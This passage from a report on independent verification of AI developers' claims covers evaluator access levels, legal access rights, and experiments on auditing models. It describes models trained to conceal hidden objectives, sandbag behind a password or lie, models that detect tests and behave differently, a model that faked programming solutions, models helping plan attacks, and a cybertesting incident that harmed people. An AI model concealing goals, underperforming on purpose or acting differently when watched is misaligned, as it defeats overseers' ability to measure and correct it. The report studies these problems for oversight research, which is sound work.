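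The weights are almost useless for checking a claim that the training data contained no pirated novels. The verifier needs to search the data, see records of where it came from, and have some reason to think that both are complete. A copyright lawsuit against Anthropic shows what such records can reveal. In June 2025, a federal judge in California found from evidence in the case that the company had downloaded more than seven million pirated books. The plaintiffs did not need to examine Claude's activations to establish this. The finding did not mean that Anthropic had trained a model on all of the books.

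| Claim | Sufficient access | Would staff-level access settle it? | Who can test it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names do not affect hiring advice | Many queries to the version that employers use | Yes, but it is far more than the test needs | Any customer the developer does not block |
| The model has no hidden goal | Unknown | No | The developer and, in part, verifiers it admits |
| The training data contained no pirated novels | Searchable data and complete records of its sources | Probably | The developer, verifiers it admits, and litigants with a court order |

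### What verifiers need besides the weights

Equal access to the weights alone could leave a verifier unable to use them. Developers rarely disclose how large their closed models are, but a model with a trillion weights, each stored in two bytes, would take up 2 terabytes and need 25 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold it. Ordinary methods of fine-tuning the whole model need about 16 bytes per weight, or about 200 of these chips. The verifier also needs software that can split the work between the chips, and the developer may have written its own.

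Running the tests on the developer's computers avoids most of this, but the developer might be able to watch. Brundage and colleagues want test environments in which the developer can neither see nor influence what the verifier does. They also think verifiers should get tools for searching logs, quick answers to follow-up questions, and enough computing power to rerun tests.

Time matters as much as computing power. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that failed. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. But the developer may change the model during a longer evaluation.

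Interviews can reveal things that documents do not. A release checklist shows who should approve a model, but an engineer may know that managers approved the last one before the tests had finished. For the claim about pirated novels, a verifier might learn more from an hour with the person who assembled the training data than from weeks with the model.

A verifier testing for dangerous abilities also needs a version without safeguards. When Claude Fable 5.2 blocks a request about biology, Anthropic serves an answer from an older model, Claude Opus 5, as Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) explains. A verifier who asked the public version of Fable about dangerous viruses could therefore measure what Opus 5 knows instead of what Fable knows.

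One kind of access can sometimes make up for a lack of another. Output probabilities, for example, save a verifier time, as in the test of hiring advice. But Charnock and colleagues warn that even a verifier with the complete training data would find some backdoors very hard to detect without access to the model's internals. And a verifier with only a few days will not finish reading a thousand pages of documents.

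### Charnock and colleagues' access levels

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access for external evaluators but does not define it in detail. The Code allows three standards of appropriateness: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes. Charnock and colleagues propose an access level for each. Each level includes everything in those below it.

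| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | What a verifier can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 ("best practice") | Black-box queries, checkpoints, a version without refusal training, the chain of thought, and filters the verifier can switch off | Sources and topics left out of the training data, the model's standing instructions, the developer's statements about its own tests, and how its safeguards work | At least 20 business days | Find obvious dangers and give basic assurance |
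| AL2 ("the state of the art") | Fine-tuning on the verifier's own data, output probabilities, control over how the model picks its words, and the filters' responses | The settings the product runs on, and the methods behind the developer's tests | At least 20 business days | Estimate abilities more accurately and attack the safeguards in a targeted way |
| AL3 ("more innovative") | Activations, gradients, fine-tuning toward any objective, and the filters themselves | A breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and transcripts, and rules on staff access | More than 20 business days | Look for hidden abilities and check the developer's reported results |

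Here "gray-box" access at AL2 includes some fine-tuning, which other sources count as white-box access.

AL1 would be enough for the claim about hiring advice but nearly useless for the claim about pirated novels. At AL1 and AL2, the verifier learns which sources the developer says it left out, which is the claim the verifier is supposed to check. Charnock and colleagues include controlled searches of the data in their fullest category of disclosure, but their summary of AL3 mentions only a detailed breakdown and an account of how the developer selected the data. They designed the levels for tests of dangerous capabilities, though, not copyright disputes.

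Even the lowest level gives verifiers more access than they usually get, including about four times as long as the evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no leading developer that had given outsiders more than 20 business days, or more information about training data than AL1 includes. They wrote that no external evaluator had yet tried white-box access on a closed model. They think developers could provide AL2 now.

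The match between the levels and the Code is their own interpretation. They acknowledge that people can reasonably read the Code differently, and that a developer might follow best practice or even the state of the art and still fail to comply.

### The AI Assurance Levels

Charnock and colleagues classify what a verifier receives, while Brundage and colleagues classify how far a reader can rely on the verifier's conclusion. Their scheme covers the whole company as well as the model and has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At the lowest level, the verifier takes much of what the developer says on trust, while at the highest it should be able to detect a developer that is trying hard to deceive it.

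| Level | Access and time | Example of a conclusion | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks of black-box access to several versions, with the chain of thought, some internal documents, written statements from the company and interviews with key staff | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that take skill to bring out, undisclosed models, and any deliberate concealment |
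| AAL-2 | Months of gray-box access, with samples of logs, records of computing use and of decisions, and interviews across departments | The verifier reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its own release rules | Problems in areas the verifier did not sample, secret training runs, and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Years of white-box access to all models, with continuous monitoring and authority to examine anything | The company has carried out no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
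| AAL-4 | Permanent monitoring by independently selected teams, with tamper-evident logs, hardware inspections and unannounced visits | The company kept to a limit on computing power, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Unknown methods of evasion, and chips that someone tampered with before delivery |

A verifier can be high on one of the two scales and low on the other. Someone with AL3 access to one model for six weeks could study it thoroughly and still not know that the company was using a more dangerous model internally. Brundage and colleagues call this "portfolio blindness". They also warn about changes to the software around a model. If a developer gives its recruitment product different instructions from the version it sends to verifiers, a finding of no problems with hiring advice may not apply to the product.

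AAL-4 also goes beyond staff-level access. An ordinary safety researcher at an AI company cannot search a data center without warning or test chips for tampering. But a verifier who has to rule out deliberate deception by the company may need to do both, because the company's records could be part of the deception.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for leading AI models generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They thought AAL-2 would be achievable by mid-2026. With enough investment, AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, though they were unsure about both. They roughly estimate that an AAL-1 engagement would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year.

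### Academics with only the public API

Most academics who study closed models have the same access as other customers, and they can lose it for doing their research. To find out whether a model will help with a crime, a researcher has to ask it to, which may break the developer's terms of service. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) summarizes a review of seven major developers, none of which offered comprehensive protection for outside research. Some companies had suspended researchers who reported flaws.

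"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposes a "safe harbor", in which developers promise not to sue or ban people who test their models in good faith. Researchers who look for security flaws in ordinary software already have similar protection from many companies and, in the United States, from Justice Department policy. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the idea in March 2024.

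A safe harbor can require researchers to report what they find and avoid harming anyone, and a developer can still ban people who break those rules. This helps address the reasonable concern that criminals will claim to be researchers when they are caught. Researchers' accounts are harder to protect than their legal position, because an automated filter may suspend a researcher before anyone asks what the research was for.

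A safe harbor would help considerably in checking the claim about hiring advice, especially for a critic who expected an embarrassing result. It would help little with the other two claims, because permission to test an API does not include access to activations or training data.

### Anthropic and OpenAI test each other

Rival developers have the skills and computers that most academics lack. In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran its internal safety tests on the other's public models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's side of the exchange.

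OpenAI and Anthropic each tested the other's models through the public API, and each relaxed some of its filters for the other. An automated tester built on Claude held thousands of simulated conversations with the models. OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better. This finding is more believable because Anthropic had no commercial reason to praise o3. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Anthropic expected to help with harmful requests, including requests for advice on planning terrorist attacks, and a simple direct request was often enough.

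Anthropic and OpenAI treated each other as equals, but neither had staff-level access to the other's models. Anthropic could not run tests that required OpenAI's private chain of thought. Anthropic also left out o3-pro, a flagship model, because its testing software did not work well with the API o3-pro used. Anthropic knew its own models better and had more access to them, so Bowman and colleagues did not emphasize precise comparisons between the companies' models.

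The access was enough to show that some of OpenAI's models would help with dangerous requests under certain instructions, but not how often ChatGPT did so, because ChatGPT can have extra instructions and filters that the API lacks. An academic with an ordinary account could not have repeated the exercise exactly, because OpenAI had not relaxed any filters for ordinary accounts.

### Government institutes

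Government institutes often get access that academics do not, but they can lose it at short notice. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026, without first submitting it to UK AISI. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* cites a *Financial Times* report that similar American organizations got access.

The institute could not test the model as a customer instead, because Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to approved partners. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told the chair of a parliamentary committee that, according to Anthropic, no organization outside the United States had the model.

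Three weeks later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cites a *Politico* report that the White House had asked both companies not to share the models with UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. An American official described this as the policy for every new frontier model. Neither company had confirmed the request when the article was published. Weeks earlier, UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, so any such policy evidently did not always exclude the institute.

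If the report is right, both the developer and the government can decide who checks the developer's claims. A government can favor its own institute, perhaps for security reasons it does not want to explain. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that the Trump administration had declined to publish its AI security framework, and that organizations on both the left and the right had asked for its release.

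The exclusion did not last. UK AISI, METR and a group called Frontier Design all tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release in November, according to Help Net Security. UK AISI tested a pre-release version and found that it very often suspected it was in an alignment test. If Anthropic had excluded the institute again, the public would have had less independent evidence about how often the model suspects it is being tested, which affects how to interpret all the other safety tests.

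Equal treatment matters for the same reason Boyle wanted more than one witness to an experiment. If an American and a British institute test the same model, each can expose the other's mistakes, and neither has to rely on the other's government. A developer can reasonably refuse to give the weights to a verifier that cannot keep them safe, but it should apply the same standard to all verifiers and say what the standard is.

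### Security, trade secrets and cost

The most serious objection to deeper access is that it gives thieves and spies more opportunities. Tlaie and Farrell would prefer verifiers to work on the developer's premises, but think this isn't feasible yet, so they concentrate on making remote tests safer. A restricted interface that keeps the weights on the company's servers reduces the risk, but the signals it provides can still reveal parts of the model's design. Charnock and colleagues suggest borrowing precautions from other industries, such as accounts that expire automatically, permissions limited to what each person needs, and a log of every file a verifier opens.

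Preventing theft does not prevent every kind of harm. In the UK AISI exercise that harmed real people, Claude Mythos 5 was running without its cybersecurity safeguards, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts 9 of the model's 43 runs as harmful. Nobody stole anything from Anthropic, and a more secure interface to the weights would not have helped. The institute no longer enables internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests. Verifiers who receive a model without safeguards therefore need their own safety rules, and a developer has good reason to ask about those rules before granting access.

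Trade secrets require slightly different precautions. When two companies discuss a merger, they often give confidential documents to a "clean team", whose members take no part in decisions where the information would create a conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues think AI developers could do something similar, or let different verifiers examine different parts of the company. But splitting the work makes it easier to miss problems caused by interactions between the parts, so someone still has to see enough to combine the findings.

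Cost is a weak objection for the largest developers, since a $1 million AAL-2 engagement would be 0.01% of spending for a company that spends $10 billion on AI. Staff time and delay probably matter more. Only 15 business days passed between the releases of Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, so a 20-day test of one would have had to overlap with work on the next. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one staff member to coordinate with evaluators, and agreeing on standard terms so the two sides do not have to negotiate each time.

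Graded access could limit all these burdens. Under Charnock and colleagues' scheme, AL1 might be enough for a minor update, AL2 for a large jump in ability, and AL3 when the decision to release a model depends on the result. This seems sensible, but somebody has to decide which updates are minor, and version numbers are a poor guide. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, said that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results at finding security flaws in the Firefox browser. If the developer alone classifies its releases, it also chooses how closely outsiders can examine them.

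### What the law requires

The EU Code has the most detailed rules on access, but signing it is voluntary. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed in 2025, and Meta refused. The underlying law, the EU AI Act, applies to developers that sell in Europe whether or not they sign. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could enforce the duties on general-purpose models from August 2026.

As Charnock and colleagues explain, the Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. For monitoring after release, signatories have to give external evaluators access to the model's chain of thought and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The Code also tells signatories to publish their criteria for choosing these evaluators and not to retaliate against those who test responsibly. These provisions include a limited safe harbor and come closer to equal treatment than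 most arrangements do, but the developer still judges evaluators' applications.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and does much less for verifiers. Large developers must explain how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and report how much outside evaluators took part. The law gives those evaluators no right of access, so a developer could apparently comply by reporting that nobody outside the company took part.

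In the United States, *The FRONTIER Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026) would create a right of access for some verifiers. The bill has three tiers of duties. The lowest covers every developer that trains a model using more than 10^26 calculations. These developers would have to publish a report on each new model and tell the government about serious safety incidents, but would not have to admit a verifier. Verifiers would get access in the two higher tiers, which the House's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) defines by revenue and AI spending over the previous three years:

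- **Large developers** have revenue above $50 million and have spent at least $1 billion on AI. They would need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own safety framework. Auditors would get timely access to the records, staff and systems reasonably necessary for the job, but the developer could make them read documents on its premises and restrict their notes.
- **Very large developers** have revenue above $5 billion and have spent at least $10 billion on AI. They would also have to hire a government-licensed verifier to judge whether their precautions are adequate. The verifier could ask for unredacted material, and would have to describe any significant limit on its access in a report to the government at least every six months.

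The bill adopts the idea of sufficient access, since a verifier would be entitled to whatever its task reasonably requires. That task concerns catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model escapes its developer's control and causes a disaster. The bill might therefore help a licensed verifier investigate a hidden goal. It would probably not entitle anyone to investigate hiring advice or pirated novels, and it would give no access to academics the developer had not hired.

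The bill is not law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that its sponsors introduced it on July 23, 2026, and that the House referred it to two committees. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI has backed mandatory independent audits. The original text would have stopped states from imposing new audit and transparency duties. On November 19, one of the sponsors, Lori Trahan, released a summary of a revised version that would preserve state laws that are more protective. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the full revised text was still unpublished ten days later. If Congress does not pass the bill before its current term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

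## What deeper access adds: the experiments

The FRONTIER Act would entitle licensed verifiers to whatever access their task reasonably requires. Applying that standard depends on knowing how much each kind of access helps. People argued about this for some time before anyone measured it.

### The argument against relying on black-box access

In 2021, while the European Union was drafting its AI Act, Google told it that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues, who cite this statement as unsubstantiated, argued in 2024 that black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit, partly because a finite number of queries can reveal failures but cannot rule them out.

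Their best example is an audit for flattery, which tests whether a model tailors its answers to the user's politics. With black-box access, the auditor can only collect conversations and look for pandering. With access to activations, the auditor can also train a small classifier to detect from the model's internal signals whether the user claimed to be conservative or liberal. If no classifier can do this, the model has probably not kept the information and so cannot pander to it. That would be stronger evidence than many transcripts without pandering. If a classifier succeeds, that would prove little, because a model can encode a user's politics without acting on them.

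Casper and colleagues also argue that deeper access makes the search for failures faster. Many black-box attacks, for example, are slow substitutes for attacks that use gradients. Some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from researchers who had developed them on an open-weight model and then found that they worked on the closed ones too. (This also shows that an outsider can sometimes get the benefit of white-box access without having it.)

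The paper surveys techniques but does not measure how much more often an auditor with deeper access finds a real problem. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, which defends black-box access as the minimum, has much the same gap. It raises the question of when an audit needs more than black-box access.

### Auditing games

One way to test what deeper access adds is an auditing game, in which some researchers give a model a secret and others try to discover it. The best-known example is in "Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives" (2025), by Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues. The secret was an objective of exploiting flaws in reward models, the automated graders that developers use to score a model's answers during training. The researchers trained a model on invented documents about 52 supposed flaws, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate,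 and then trained it to exploit most of them and conceal its objective. The model also exploited flaws it had read about but had not been trained to exploit, which suggests that it had acquired a general aim of getting high scores from the graders rather than separate habits.

Four teams had three days to find out what was wrong with the model. Three of them could use its weights and training data, and all three found its hidden objective. The fourth team, which had only API access, did not find it.

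This result is what Casper and colleagues would predict, but it comes from one model and four teams. If access made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, the chance that it would be the team with the API was one in four. The teams also had different members. The losing team lacked both the weights and the training data, so the result cannot show which of them mattered. The training data may have mattered a great deal, because it contained documents about the flaws the model was exploiting. If a model picked up a bad aim by accident, its training data might contain no such documents.

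Auditors did much worse in a game about sandbagging (performing below one's true ability). In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team of three or four people, working with UK AISI, trained five models. Two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless but had distracting quirks, such as overusing double negatives. A blue team of similar size then had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbagging models. It could read transcripts, try different prompts, and use probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's activations.

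The blue team classified one of the five models correctly. It flagged all three harmless models as sandbaggers and missed one of the two real sandbaggers. Black-box methods failed because the red team had trained the sandbaggers to imitate a real, weaker model, so their wrong answers looked like honest mistakes. The probes did better, but the double negatives caused false positives.

The blue team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune the models. Fine-tuning on a single correct answer to a test question restored the sandbaggers' full performance. But it sometimes improved the harmless models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. The blue team still classified only two of the five models correctly. However, a verifier who mainly wants to know what a model can do may not need to know whether it was sandbagging, because fine-tuning gives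 a better measurement of its ability either way.

This experiment was also small, with one blue team and ten models, including five from a practice round. Taylor and colleagues warn that a password lock may be easier to undo than sandbagging that a model developed on its own.

### Replacing the auditors with an AI agent

Human auditors are scarce, and they can't repeat an audit once they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) instead used an AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. They made 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained each model not to admit to its behavior. The agent investigated every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behavior and succeeded if any was right.

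With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools were all black-box. In the most successful one, a second AI model wrote many pieces of raw text for the target to continue, which raised the success rate to 58.0%. White-box tools helped somewhat with the models easiest to audit, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the models most strongly trained against confessing, they lowered it by three or four percentage points. One white-box tool, which pushed the target's activations toward honesty, cut the overall success rate to 22.3%. The altered models often falsely admitted to misbehavior, and the agent wasted time on false leads.

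These results count against Casper and colleagues less than they seem to. The successful black-box tools included writing the start of the model's reply and sending text without the usual chat format, and companies that sell access to closed models often do not allow either. The agent was also not very good at using what the white-box tools showed it. One model faked solutions to impossible programming problems, and a tool that reads activations pointed to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent still asked generic questions about puzzles and code. A more capable auditor might have identified the faking.

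Sheshadri and colleagues also note that they planted each behavior with narrow fine-tuning, which may make it easier to find than one that emerges over a long training run. *AuditBench* shows fairly clearly that activations are of little use to an auditor who cannot interpret them. A human team with a week to learn a developer's unfamiliar tools could easily have the same problem.

In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an auditing agent tried to identify biases that researchers had planted in a set of clinical models. The agent's success with black-box tools rose with how often a model mentioned the bias in its chain of thought (rank correlation 0.79). So black-box audits may work well for a model that reasons openly about what it is doing, provided the auditor can read the reasoning, and badly for one that does not.

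### Trading access for data and computing power

A developer that refuses to open its model could offer a verifier something else, such as more queries. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested whether this would be a good substitute. Their auditor is a probe that they train to answer one question about a model, and they vary three resources:

- **Access:** at first the probe gets only the model's outputs, then also its output probabilities or raw score, and then its hidden layers. (A model processes an input in a series of layers, and each produces its own activations.) The layers come in order, starting with the one closest to the output.
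- **Data:** the number of queries or transcripts.
- **Computing power:** the size of the probe.

They trained the probe 64 times for each combination and looked for combinations that did equally well. For example, if 3,000 queries without the hidden layers work as well as 100 with them, either can replace the other.

The first task was to estimate bias. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers to give yes-or-no answers about people from two groups, and the probe had to estimate the difference between the groups' rates of "yes". With a reasonably large probe, going from 4 queries to 100 reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points. Access to the hidden layers reduced it by only 1 to 3. This makes sense because the bias is a property of the outputs, so the outputs already contain what the auditor needs. It supports the view that any customer with enough queries can check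 a claim about hiring advice. (Output probabilities helped more in the earlier example about CVs because the verifier there compared CVs that differed only in the name. Here the probe compared different people.)

The second task was to catch a developer that cheats. Imagine that an auditor asks how a lender's model treats a certain applicant, and the developer reports the model's answer for somebody else. For each query, Goyal and colleagues chose the most similar input for which the model gave the opposite answer with about the same confidence. They measured the probe's success by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). To interpret this number, pick one manipulated answer and one honest answer at random, and compare the suspicion scores that the probe gives them:

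AUROC = P(the manipulated answer scores higher) + ½ × P(the scores are equal)

A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and one that guesses has 0.5.

With the model's predictions alone, the AUROC stayed at about 0.50 regardless of the number of queries or the size of the probe, because either applicant could have received the same "yes". On average, adding the raw score raised the AUROC by 0.08, the hidden layer closest to the output added another 0.06, the middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer closest to the input added 0.05, bringing the average to about 0.69. The layer closest to the input probably helps because it retains details of the input that later layers have lost. More queries helped most once the probe had some of these internals, and made little difference beyond about 100.

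In practice, the auditor would have to get the model's internals from the developer it suspects. The simulated developer swapped the input but reported the activations the model really produced on the new input. A developer more determined to cheat could also fabricate the activations, although Goyal and colleagues expect that to be harder than changing a single answer. An auditor might do better to send the same query from an ordinary customer's account and compare the answers, which is roughly how engineers caught Volkswagen cheating on emissions tests.

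The classifiers in both tasks had only five inputs and fewer than 1,000 parameters each, and the researchers trained them on synthetic data. The results illustrate why access matters for some questions and not for others, but the effects may be much larger or smaller for a language model.

### Detecting lies

The third task used four open-weight language models with between 24 and 72 billion parameters. Each model received an instruction either to answer truthfully or to deceive, then had to say whether a simple statement was true. In one case, Llama claimed that Bishkek, the capital of Kyrgyzstan, was a type of traditional Kyrgyz cuisine. A wrong answer counted as a lie only if the model normally got that statement right. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instruction.

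The table gives the average AUROC across the four models for the largest probe.

| What the probe receives | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the reply | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Also a summary of the output probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Also the hidden layer closest to the output | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Also five deeper layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

A probe given one of the model's hidden layers and 100 transcripts scored 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 scored by a probe given 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. The 0.90 is a gray-box result because the probe used output probabilities. The black-box score was 0.86. Deeper layers added very little, so developers worried about leaks might be able to give verifiers most of the benefit by sharing a single layer.

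Raising the AUROC from 0.90 to 0.98 can more than double the share of lies a verifier catches. Suppose the verifier can tolerate false alarms on 1% of honest replies, and the scores of lies and honest replies follow bell curves of the same width. A detector with an AUROC of 0.90 would then catch about 30% of lies, and one with an AUROC of 0.98 would catch about 72%. But if only one reply in 1,000 is a lie, even the better detector will raise about 14 false alarms for every lie it catches.

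The amount of extra data needed to make up for shallower access also varied a lot between models. For Mistral, 3,000 transcripts with output probabilities gave a better result than 100 transcripts with a hidden layer (0.88 against 0.85). For Qwen, the larger set gave a worse result (0.88 against 0.98). So a developer cannot assume that a given number of extra queries will make up for withholding activations. A verifier also cannot work out this amount in advance for a new closed model, because measuring it requires the access that is in dispute.

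Larger probes helped little, adding at most 0.035, but verifiers may still need a lot of computing power. The study measured computing power only by the size of the probe, which for lie detection went up to about 30,000 parameters per level of access. This measure excludes the computation needed to run the language model, and the study did not include fine-tuning, the compute-intensive part of OpenAI's experiment on gpt-oss.

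### Lies of a new kind

Goyal and colleagues then tested the same probes on types of lies that were not in the training data. In some cases, a user announced a harmful purpose and the model pretended not to know an answer or chose the wrong option. In others, the model described its own character falsely. With full access and all the data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. By the same bell-curve calculation as before, a detector with that score catches about 4% of lies.

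More access sometimes made lie detection worse. When the lie was choosing a wrong option, probes for Llama and Mistral scored 0.57 and 0.56 with output probabilities, but 0.49 and 0.47, no better than guessing, with all the hidden layers. With full access, raising the number of transcripts from 100 to 3,000 also lowered the average score on new types of lie from about 0.70 to 0.67. But when Qwen pretended not to know an answer, full access raised the AUROC from 0.63 to 0.87.

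A likely explanation, which Goyal and colleagues also suggest, is that the probes had partly learned to detect something other than lying. The researchers recorded the activations while the instruction to deceive was in the model's context, so a probe could do well by recognizing traces of that instruction. In the cases that worry people most, nobody has told the model to lie. For Llama, the probes did best on the new type in which the instructions could also tell the model to lie (0.81).

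A verifier using such a detector on a closed model is usually looking for deception that the developer did not anticipate, so 0.67 is probably a better guide to the detector's performance than 0.99. To find out which figure applies, the verifier would need reliably labeled examples of the new kind of lie, and if these were easy to get, it would hardly need the detector. A verifier with white-box access and a high test score could therefore be more confident than a black-box tester without being much more accurate.

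### Suppressing a model's awareness of tests

White-box access also lets an evaluator change a model's activations while it runs, which is called steering. Evaluators use it mainly to counter evaluation awareness. They begin with pairs of similar prompts, where one member of each pair describes an agent that realizes somebody is testing it and the other does not. They record the model's activations a on both and average the difference:

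v = average of [a(aware prompt) − a(matched prompt)]

During the real test, they subtract some of this vector from the model's activations:

a′ = a − s × v

Here s is the steering strength. If v captures how the model represents being in a test, the steered model should behave more as if it were dealing with a real user.

There is good evidence that models have some internal representation of being tested. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) made a vector from just 16 pairs of prompts and used it to distinguish tests from real conversations in six open-weight models, with an AUROC above 0.7 at each model's best layer. But on individual prompts, the internal signal had almost no relation to whether the model mentioned being in a test (the correlation never exceeded 0.19). This supports giving verifiers access to activations, since what a model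 writes may be a poor guide to what it has recognized. The result also calls for caution, because the vector may not quite measure awareness of being tested.

Anthropic steered an early version of Claude Mythos Preview with three vectors, for awareness of tests, sensitivity to monitoring, and behaving differently when unobserved. It used a strength of 0.1, where 1 is the typical size of the model's activations. Stronger steering began to produce garbled or strange outputs. The steered model mentioned tests less often and misbehaved moderately more. The largest increase was in cooperation with people who wanted to misuse it. Deception rose only slightly, and no conversation scored above 4 out of 10 for it. The steered model still misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 did without steering.

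In May 2026 Apollo Research argued that developers should let external evaluators do this too. It pointed out that Anthropic's tools had detected unspoken awareness of testing in 6.5% of cases for Mythos Preview, while the model had mentioned being tested in only 0.8%. An evaluator who read only the chain of thought would have missed most of these cases. Apollo wants evaluators to get activations by default wherever they can reasonably suspect such awareness. It also wants "steerable endpoints", which would let an evaluator use the developer's own steering without receiving the weights. More generally, it argues that if a developer's internal tests relied on some form of access, outsiders should get the equivalent unless the developer can show that it is unnecessary.

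Apollo would benefit from this policy, since testing models is its business, but the argument seems right. If a developer cites steered tests as evidence that its model is safe, outsiders who cannot run such tests have to take that evidence on trust. As with Mythos Preview, Anthropic's June 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5 found significant awareness of testing that the model did not always express. Charnock and colleagues' highest access level would include the activations that steering requires.

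### Whether a steered model is evidence about the original

No customer uses the steered model, so its behavior matters only for predicting how the ordinary model behaves when it does not suspect a test. The prediction is sound if steering removes the model's awareness of the test and changes nothing else, but there are reasons to doubt both conditions.

Steering can cause misbehavior by itself. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) reports that a vector meant only to make a small Qwen model more concise also made it more vulnerable to attacks on its safeguards. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), a vector from one narrow task made models misbehave much more broadly. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) reports that side effects generally grow with steering strength. So a steered model might behave badly even if the original model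 never behaves differently when tested.

Anthropic anticipated this objection and also steered the model with vectors from irrelevant pairs of sentences, such as one about a train arriving at a station and one about it leaving. These had smaller or no clear effects. The difference between the two kinds of steering is a much better estimate than the raw increase, but it does not establish that awareness of tests was responsible. A vector that makes a model less suspicious of tests may also make it less suspicious of people, and the model would then help more of them with harmful requests whether or not it had thought about tests. The largest effect Anthropic found was an increase in this kind of help. A useful further control would be a vector for distrust of users in general. *SteerCheck* (2026) examines which controls are needed to attribute a change to the concept a vector is supposed to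 represent, and warns that some randomized controls still overlap with the target.

Steering may also leave models with some awareness of being tested. When Heidari and colleagues steered models toward the "test" side of their vector, the models mentioned tests more. Steering them the other way did not consistently reduce such mentions, but these were already so rare that there was little to reduce. A model could also notice the steering itself. *Steering Awareness* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned to detect steering caught up to 95.5% of it when the vectors were for unfamiliar concepts, with no false alarms on unsteered controls. Because these models were specially trained, the result is weak evidence about commercial models, but evaluators should not assume that models cannot detect steering.

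Verifiers with black-box access can use a cruder method and tell the model that it is not being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) found that this worked better than steering on a model whose outputs contained a marker that tracked how test-like a prompt seemed. A more sophisticated model might not believe the statement, or might take it as a sign of a test.

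A steered result is therefore most useful as a lead. If misbehavior rises well above the level seen with irrelevant vectors, someone should investigate why. No rise is mildly reassuring, provided there is separate evidence that awareness fell.

The best way to judge a steering method would be to compare its results with real use. If a model broke a rule in 1% of ordinary tests, 3% of steered tests and 3% of similar real cases, the steered test would be the better predictor. Steering could also make a test less accurate. OpenAI's six models respected warnings less often in a test than in real use, so a vector that made them respect warnings even less often in the test would have increased the error. An outside verifier with only a steerable endpoint could not discover this, because the comparison also requires records of real use.

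## Checking a claim without disclosing the model

A developer has good reasons not to hand over its weights, activations or records of real use. Evaluators also have good reasons to keep their questions private, because a test loses much of its value once the developer has seen them, and questions about weapons or hacking can be dangerous in themselves. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, explain that usually either the evaluator has sent its prompts to the developer and relied on a contract to keep them private, or the developer has handed over the weights. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) considers whether cryptography or special hardware could protect both sides, which they can now do for some claims.

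### Fixing a file with a fingerprint

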